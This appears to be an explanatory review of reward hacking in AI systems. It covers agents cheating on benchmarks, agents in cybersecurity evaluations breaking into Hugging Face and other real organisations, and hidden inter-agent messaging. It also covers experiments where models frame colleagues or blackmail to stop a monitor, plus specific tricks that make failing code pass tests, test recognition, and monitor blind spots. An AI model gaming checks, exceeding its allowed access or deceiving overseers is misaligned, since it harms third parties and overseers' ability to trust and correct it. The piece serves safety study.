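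Rogero argues more convincingly that the methods have become more elaborate. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers online. It found them twice and failed 16 times. In June, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and concluded that in 63% of the successful ones, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution rather than worked one out. When the Qwen team blocked some of the routes to such solutions, its agents tried others.

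### Tests with effects on real systems

Evaluations of hacking skill carry an additional risk because the skills they test are also useful for escaping the test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute counted as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model took to reach its goal. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

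According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, one model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside while working on a task that a set-up mistake had made unsolvable. The attempt triggered an alarm, and the institute said it might have succeeded against weaker security.

#### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Rogero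 reports several other victims.

Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available parameters, to analyse the attack because the safeguards in leading American models interfered with the work.

There had been warning signs. Rogero, citing a talk at the Black Hat security conference, writes that OpenAI's models had been misusing one of the company's internal systems for more than two months. At first they used it to pass messages, and later they had administrator privileges. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access and fixed the weaknesses but continued training, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Rogero argues that training during those months rewarded the agents for working together to find exploits. That would be true if the exploits raised their scores, but he does not report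 the scores.

Accounts of the motive differ slightly. The Decoder describes the attack as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution. METR, which studied the agents' reasoning and communication, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Either way, the agents wanted a better score. These accounts contain no evidence that they wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to motive, and the hundreds of agents may not all have had the same one. Some may have joined mainly because messages from other agents made the attack part of their task.

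An experiment with an older model makes METR's interpretation more plausible. As Rogero describes it, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. They then gave the model tasks in which these conflicted. It strongly favoured what it believed the grader would reward, increasingly so as training progressed.

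OpenAI moved to contain the agents and announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate.

#### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic found similar problems when it reviewed its own tests. On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Set-up mistakes had let the models reach systems outside the test. Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, says that the company had stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations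 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

The two companies' cases differ in scale and in what is known about why they happened. METR linked the attack on Hugging Face to the agents' interest in the scorer. A model in a faulty evaluation may instead attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise.

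#### Neither simulation nor customer use

In a simulation such as Thaman's, an agent can tamper with files and invent results without affecting anyone else. The agents in these incidents reached other organisations' systems, and those organisations had not agreed to take part and had to deal with the consequences. The incidents are therefore better evidence than a simulation of what such agents will do when the damage is real, although the agents may not have known it was real.

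In these incidents, the agents were doing tasks that OpenAI and Anthropic had designed to bring out the agents' hacking skills, not work that a customer had requested. Some ran with fewer safeguards than a product would have. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer's coding agent would do anything comparable. Nobody ran the same agents with a different scorer to see whether the attack would still happen, so the evidence about cause comes from reading what the agents wrote.

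Only some of what the agents did was reward hacking. An evaluation of hacking skill is meant to measure whether an agent can solve the problem it is given. Searching for how the scorer works or for stored answers would raise the score without demonstrating that skill, so on METR's reading, the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt at reward hacking, even if the agents gained nothing from it.

The unauthorised messages between agents are harder to classify. If they helped the agents score higher, they were part of the hack. If the agents used them only to share honest work, the agents were still solving the problem, but they broke the isolation rule and the results no longer measured what one agent could do alone. Taking over an administrator's powers was a serious security breach whatever the purpose, but it was reward hacking only to the extent that the agents used those powers to raise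 their scores.

The same criterion applies to Anthropic's cases. A model that broke into a real company to get an answer it was supposed to work out was reward hacking. A model that mistook a real company for its assigned target was doing the task as it understood it, and the fault was in the test's boundaries rather than its scoring.

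## Anthropic's experiments with implanted knowledge of reward hacks

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond what the training taught. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they trained models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws and found that the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to hack its reward can also start to misbehave in other situations. Their reward was programmatic, and they used human feedback only later, as a possible remedy for the misalignment.

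### From test tricks to wider misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model and supplied it with knowledge of three ways to make failing code appear to pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three:

- The code stops the test program early, with the exit code that signals success.
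- The code returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- The code comes with a configuration file that makes the test program report failures as passes.

The researchers gave the model knowledge of the reward hacks either by training it on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented articles and blog posts, or by describing them in the system prompt. The model then went through reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and where these hacks worked.

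After the model had learned to hack, the researchers gave it six tests of wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes its own versions of two of them. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the use of AI if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives the model a reason to frame someone. In the other, the firm is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. Other tests covered sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

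According to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), by Yudelson and Ivanov, the model misbehaved on all six. The synthetic documents alone had not caused the misbehaviour, although Jose and Stastny say that avoiding any initial effect required a particular set of documents, diluted until only 1% of the training text described reward hacking.

ChatGPT's creature metaphors had also spread to places where nothing rewarded them, but the habit itself was the same. Framing a colleague, by contrast, has little in common with stopping a test program early. Jose and Stastny suggest that text on the web links reward hacking with broader wrongdoing, so that training a model to reward hack also makes broader wrongdoing more likely.

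### Is the result artificial?

The researchers planted the knowledge and chose environments where using it would be rewarded. It is therefore unsurprising that the model learned to hack, and how often it hacked is weak evidence about ordinary training. But the researchers did not reward the model for framing colleagues or sabotaging research. Critics of the set-up have to explain why knowledge of test tricks would produce that behaviour.

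One defence is that the planted knowledge is realistic, because documents about reward hacks could easily enter a model's pretraining data and may already have done so. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, make this point in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They repeated the experiment with publicly available models and about 70,000 synthetic documents. Both sizes of Olmo 3 learned to hack from the documents, while two GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives the misbehaviour rates for the runs in which the model learned to hack.

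| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages depend heavily on one test, and in the first run the other five average only 2.4%. The 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved significantly more than a copy trained the same way but with no hacks available. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its copy had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Unlike in Anthropic's experiment, training on the documents alone raised misbehaviour in two of the four models, so some of the misbehaviour in such a run may come from the documents rather than from learning to use the hacks.

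When Golechha and colleagues instead described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs, but their misbehaviour again varied. Hu and colleagues, who tested four other open models, also found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. They did not look for wider misalignment.

Jose and Stastny got a more consistent result from Llama 3.3 70B without using synthetic documents. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and described two hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, and did not rise in runs where it never learned. The effect therefore does not require synthetic documents, though the researchers still told this model about the hacks.

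Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in a varied set of hackable coding environments and left them to discover the hacks without help. Both models hacked often. GPT-OSS wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also hacked more in some environments they had never seen. But they almost never failed the six tests from Anthropic's experiment, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training.

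This is the strongest evidence for the objection, and Yudelson and Ivanov think the missing documents may matter. Documents that discuss reward hacking might teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas a model that finds many different hacks by itself may learn only a set of techniques. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The models were not Claude, the environments were almost all about software, and the training may have been too short. Both models can become broadly misaligned, and did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples. A commenter on their post says that several unpublished attempts to produce the effect through reinforcement learning had failed before Anthropic's paper. If so, the published studies overstate how easily it occurs.

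Some of the original researchers answered the objection with a larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They call this a plausible proxy for a real training run at a company that had made no significant effort to prevent reward hacking.

In simulations based on the summer's cybersecurity incidents, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training, which suggests that the training caused the attacks. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to the real incidents.

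Yet the model seemed well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or reward for misconduct, and the researchers found no evidence of research sabotage, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported. So the newer work is evidence of a somewhat different danger from the one in the 2025 paper. Hacking made this model willing to do serious harm for a score, but did not make it malicious in general. The researchers also chose to use 80 hackable environments, and a company that removes most of its faulty environments might see much less of this behaviour.

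### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour with tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to fix their misaligned model with standard RLHF safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over several steps.

If all the prompts look like a user asking a question, the policy learns how to answer such questions. What it will do with a company's email account depends on how well that training generalises, and here it generalised poorly. A more varied set of safety prompts did work, which suggests that the problem was the narrow range of training prompts rather than RLHF itself.

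Anthropic had seen the same problem in its products. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers looked back at Claude 4, which in fictional scenarios would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Nearly all of its training on harmful requests had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers say this was enough for models used mostly for chat but did not prepare Claude to act as an agent. They attribute the blackmail to this gap rather than to a reward that favoured it, so Claude 4 is evidence about the limits of chat training, not about reward hacking. Adding tool descriptions to the same training prompts substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

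However, chat training can carry over to agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues wrote a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these cut its misbehaviour in agentic scenarios from 22% to almost zero, though the examples contained no tools and Claude faced no dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate fell only to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. By comparison, training on about 10,000 examples of Claude declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test reduced the rate only to 15%.

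People who judge a product by its conversations may be looking only where the safety training worked. If a reviewer reads 1,000 randomly chosen chats and finds nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful chats is very probably below 0.3%. But the reviewer learns nothing about how the same model behaves when it can edit files and send emails, and reading another 10,000 chats would not help. User ratings have the same limit if most of them come from chats.

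Adding a few tasks with tools is not enough either. The model Qi and colleagues trained looked aligned in ordinary audits but misbehaved when it could see a grader to satisfy. In its assessment of the real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Reviewers have to guess which situations matter, and Anthropic learned of this one from the incidents.

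### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the hacks, making safety training more varied, and using a prompt during training that permitted the hack. Jose and Stastny describe the last, which researchers call inoculation prompting, as the most reliable. According to one such prompt, the model's only goal is to pass the tests, and reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

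Jose and Stastny reproduced this. Their models came to hack on nearly every problem, but with a permission prompt their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no such benefit. In their runs, average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked for hacks. When a commenter questioned this result, a member of the team agreed that the rates were too low and uncertain to conclude much from them.

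A common explanation is that the prompt changes what the hack means. A model that cheats against its instructions is learning to disobey, which could also lead it to blackmail, while a model that cheats with permission is following instructions. If this explanation were complete, a strict prohibition should increase misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by beginning, partway through training, to tell their model that hacking was a sign of a broken and unsafe AI. The model soon went back to hacking, but showed no more misalignment than before.

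Another explanation is that the model ties what it learns to the prompt, so the behaviour fades when the prompt is removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to this link, since any fixed training prompt can produce it.

A permission prompt may also leave the model less to learn. When a model learns from an example, the push towards the behaviour is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a prompt that asks for a hack raises its probability from 20% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and training changes the model less. This would fit a finding by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, that the prompts which best elicit a behaviour before training also protect best against it. They proposed using such prompts when the training signal causes faults such as reward hacking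 and sycophancy. The smaller push does not obviously explain Jose and Stastny's result, where the models learned to hack fully and only the wider harm was missing.

Permission to reward hack has to be present while the model is learning to hack. Jose and Stastny tried to give it beforehand by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

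Jose and Stastny also wrote documents that linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents reasoned that way more often after it learned to hack. They conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. They used one model and far less text than a developer might, but the experiment gives a good reason not to rely on a model's statements about its own values.

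Evidence is mixed on whether a permission prompt also reduces hacking after it is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked almost every time with the prompt and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained with such a prompt still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the test prompt, and lost most of the accuracy they should have gained from training.

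The behaviour can also come back. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, studied models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious. The models seemed normal by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and a prompt about writing insecure code did so to some extent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that unwanted behaviour can appear even under unrelated prompts, and that adding a small set of clean examples substantially reduces this. These limits matter for a product because customers write prompts the developer never tested. Jose and Stastny note that the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude include the method, so Anthropic evidently thinks it worthwhile.

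### Storing the hacks in parts that can be removed

Developers often lower the reward when a monitor flags a suspected hack, but this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the monitor without changing the reward.

Their method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of new parameters to a model, called "retain" and "forget". When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only the forget set; otherwise, it changes both. After training, the developer deletes the forget set in the hope of removing the hacking with it. The model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor, because a flagged attempt receives the same reward as any other.

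In the main test, Qwen3-8B wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and also returned the test for its own solution, which it could change. The monitor recognised one of three kinds of hack. The model used that kind in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never hacked after Ward and colleagues deleted the forget set. On a version where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When Ward and colleagues ignored the monitor, trained both sets on everything and then deleted one, hacking stayed at about 22%. Permission prompts reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

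The model in that test never used the hacks that the monitor would have missed, perhaps because the detected kind already earned full reward. GRAFT also worked in six toy environments with a model of only 135 million parameters, including cases where undetected hacks occurred in training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may absorb what the different hacks have in common. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is weak, and the method could fail where hacks have little in common.

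So far, the evidence for this method comes mostly from small models with simple monitors. All the monitors in the reinforcement learning tests followed fixed rules, and Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but only to imitate recorded coding sessions, and only once for each method. The trained model never hacked on 99 test tasks, even when told to, whereas the untrained model hacked on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, hacking stayed below 5% with most methods, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The method often reduced performance on the real task somewhat. Ward and colleagues did not test whether it prevents emergent misalignment or whether it works when the reward comes from human approval.

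### A model taught its reward model's biases

Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 dealt more directly with human feedback, though it implanted even more in the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues built a model that exploited the biases of reward models and hid that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built the same kind of model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it for others to study.

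Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, use needless decimal places or state the population of any country mentioned. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the model favour answers that exploited these biases. They kept five biases out of this stage and removed every example in which one of the five could have applied. Finally, they trained the model not to admit its objective when questioned.

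The researchers implanted most of the resulting behaviour by supplying the knowledge, rewarding the model for exploiting 46 biases and teaching it concealment directly. But the model also exploited the five biases it had only read about, so it had evidently learned something more general than 46 separate habits, roughly that it should do whatever reward models score highly. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

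This is a smaller step than the one MacDiarmid and colleagues reported, from faking test results to sabotage, because adding an unrequested film recommendation is the same sort of act as adding an unrequested population figure. In the replication, a language model counted the biases each answer exploited, and training favoured answers based on that count. The replication used no human judgements, so it can't show that ordinary RLHF would give a model such an objective.

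The experiment shows that a model can act on a written description of what its graders prefer without being rewarded for satisfying that particular preference. Real descriptions of graders' preferences are public, including much of the research on length and flattery, and future models may well be pretrained on them.

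## What laboratory and market evidence each show

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build a reward and then watch what a model does with it. Someone who suspects a hack in a product has to work in the other direction, from the behaviour back to a reward that usually only the developer can inspect. Five questions help:

1. Did the behaviour appear in real use?
2. Did the reward score it higher?
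3. Did it grow with training on that reward?
4. Did it shrink when the developer changed the reward?
5. Did it defeat the reward's purpose?

The second, third and fourth questions are about cause. A habit that came only from pretraining would not be expected to grow with the reward. The fifth question is included because a model can also learn exactly what its developer wanted.

In the table, "shown" means outsiders saw the behaviour or the company published measurements to support the answer. "Asserted" means the company gave the answer without publishing such measurements. The last column covers the unnecessary goodbyes in Meta's study of "Love" reactions.

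| Question | GPT-4o update | Creature metaphors | Composer | Meta's hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared in real use? | Shown | Shown | Asserted | Shown |
| Did the reward score it higher? | Asserted | Shown | Asserted | Asserted |
| Grew with training on that reward? | Unknown | Shown | Asserted | Shown |
| Shrank when the reward changed? | Unknown | Unknown | Asserted | Shown |
| Defeated the reward's purpose? | Asserted | Unknown | Asserted | Shown |

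Cursor's own account is the only source for the claims about Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe two hacks and two fixes, but the only measurement they publish of the hacks or the fixes is a plot of how often Composer edits code. The evidence about the reward itself is best for the creature metaphors, because OpenAI compared the scores of responses with and without the words. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate, and whether the metaphors defeated the reward's purpose is partly a matter of taste.

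Meta's study comes closest to a full set of answers because it was a controlled experiment on real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose with that weight. But two of the answers rest on this one comparison. The researchers did not test whether lowering the weight would reduce goodbyes in a version that already produced too many.

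OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o. This undid every change at once, so it doesn't show which one caused the sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI later scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. On fixed test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

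So a reward against sycophancy probably helps, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the result. If it did, part of the measured fall in sycophancy could come from flattery the grader missed.

### Experiments and products compared

Experimenters can answer the questions about cause because they control the reward. Gao and colleagues knew where every label came from, and the researchers who ran the experiment with simulated users wrote the rating instructions themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-4o on several signals at once and has not published how much weight each one had.

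Researchers running an experiment can also measure quality separately from the reward. Wen and colleagues could count false approvals because their questions had known answers. In April 2025, the closest OpenAI had to such a measure was its expert testers' feeling that the model was slightly off.

Experiments are weakest in how they represent users. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer to somebody else's question, and the other experiment used a language model to play the users. Real users bring their own problems and live with the results. Even so, the clearest figures on how flattery affects people come from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, because nobody has published a measurement of the harm from the GPT-4o update.

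Experiments also have the advantage that outsiders can check them, at least when researchers publish their code. Chandna and colleagues reran Wen and colleagues' code and found that the code cut the stories short, which changed what the results meant. If OpenAI made a comparable mistake in its account of the April update, nobody outside the company could find it.

### Why a laboratory rate is not a market rate

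An experiment gives an exact frequency, but only for the situations its researchers chose. The frequency in a product is an average over everything users ask:

market rate = sum over situations of (share of requests × rate in that situation)

If users forget to attach an image in one request out of 500, and a model bluffs in 87% of those cases, this adds less than 0.2 percentage points to its overall rate of bluffing. A laboratory test usually measures the 87% but can't show how often users forget the image.

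The GPT-5 system card gives figures on deception for two of OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The first three rows below come from tests designed around known problems, and the last comes from conversations representative of real use.

| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | o3's rate divided by GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
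| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

Deception rates for o3 were about 10 to 18 times higher in the tests than in the conversations. For GPT-5 Thinking they were 4 to 8 times higher, so dividing test results by a fixed number would not give reliable market rates. The tests also showed a larger improvement from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking than ordinary conversations did. This may be because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete similar tasks, with disabled tools and missing inputs. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since OpenAI detected deception in the conversations by having a monitor read the model's reasoning.

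Researchers sometimes strengthen the incentive as well. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a test of whether GPT-5 would falsify a log. The model was deceptive in 3.4% of runs when the prompt only stated a goal, and in 21% when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. Few chatbot users write prompts like that, but a business setting up an agent might.

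Clearer rules can reduce malicious behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model worked on simulated hacking challenges. The test examined the model's behavior as an agent, not reward hacking of human feedback. Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Each rate is therefore correct only for one way of writing the instructions.

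#### Models that recognise the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. In their work on simulating deployment, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked whether each was an evaluation or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The format often revealed that a run was a test, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question or included a request for a file called solution.py.

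Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the task. In only 1.2% of the reward hacking test runs did GPT-5.2 mention in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. But in 76% of the runs it reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Researchers call this metagaming. Reward hacking tests are meant to find some of this reasoning, so a high rate doesn't by itself make a test invalid.

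Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a test half the time. The measured rate would be 2.5%, half the rate users would encounter. Tests can also overstate misbehavior. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, and would take more care if it thought the consequences were real.

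Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much Astra reasoned, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days to test the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar warning about pre-release tests in general.

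### Counting misbehaviour in real conversations

Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what their models do for customers. OpenAI used a monitor to do this for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking in 2025.

On a set of conversations that OpenAI had already classified, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. The 81% figure may not hold in real traffic, where deception is rare and even a low rate of false alarms can account for many of the flags. If the monitor still caught 84% of deceptive replies but also flagged 1% of honest ones, a flag rate of 2.1% would mean that about 1.3% of replies were deceptive and nearly half of the flags were wrong.

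Graders can also misapply a developer's rules. OpenAI investigated a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content and found that it came from requests to translate such text, which its policies allow.

The most detailed recent figures for ChatGPT come from Williams and colleagues. They sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026, and compared the results with those for GPT-5.2 Thinking and with their forecast. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 replies for some of the categories closest to hacking human approval.

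| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its reasoning suggests is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
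| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Most of these behaviours could please a user who doesn't check, but the figures don't show that training rewards caused them. Needless requests for confirmation, which resemble Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing, became less common here. Misstatements about tools more than tripled, as the forecast predicted. Encouragement of emotional reliance rose by a factor of two and a half, which the forecast did not predict.

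The 20 categories do not include ordinary flattery. The closest are emotional reliance and reinforcing a user's delusional or paranoid beliefs. The public therefore has relative figures for how much sycophancy fell with GPT-5, but no figure for how often ChatGPT flatters its users, even though sycophancy caused OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind.

Results also depend heavily on the method. OpenAI's earlier monitor found deception in 1.6% of traffic for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The categories of dishonesty that Williams and colleagues measured for the same model total at most about 0.9%, and less if some replies fall into more than one. The samples differed, and the definitions probably did too. Both figures may be right, but comparing one model's rate from the first method with another model's rate from the second could suggest an improvement where there was none.

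#### Which conversations get counted

Because of privacy rules, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and published only aggregate figures. They also left out Temporary Chats, which people may choose for their most personal questions. If flattery or emotional reliance is more common there, the published rates are too low, and nobody outside the company can estimate by how much.

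Even large samples can miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that their audit would find anything that occurred at least 10 times. They could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations, which would produce about 20 cases in the sample. A harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear, but a product used by hundreds of millions of people could cause it regularly.

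A one-week jump in the rate after a release is also weak evidence that new training caused it, unless the jump is much larger than the usual variation between weeks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate typically varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt while the model was in use.

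#### Monitors that see less

OpenAI's system card for Astra extends the method to coding agents, which are again a contrast to systems trained on human feedback. OpenAI simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued 54,218 past tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use inside the company and not as a direct measure of what customers will experience.

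Even when tests simulated real tasks, the models sometimes recognized them as tests. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, this filter would miss any task in which a model suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning.

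OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, which the monitor relies on. If a monitor that used to catch 84% of cases now caught 42%, flags would halve even if behaviour stayed the same. Nothing suggests the loss was that large here, and the most destructive actions are often obvious without the reasoning. For subtler faults, such as presenting a guess as a fact, the reasoning may be the only sign. If this trend continues, a falling rate of detected deception will be harder to interpret.

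### What outsiders can find out

Researchers without access to a company's records can use public collections of conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how well this works with WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024. They had three OpenAI models write new replies to the last message in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

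On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the categories that depend on reasoning rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

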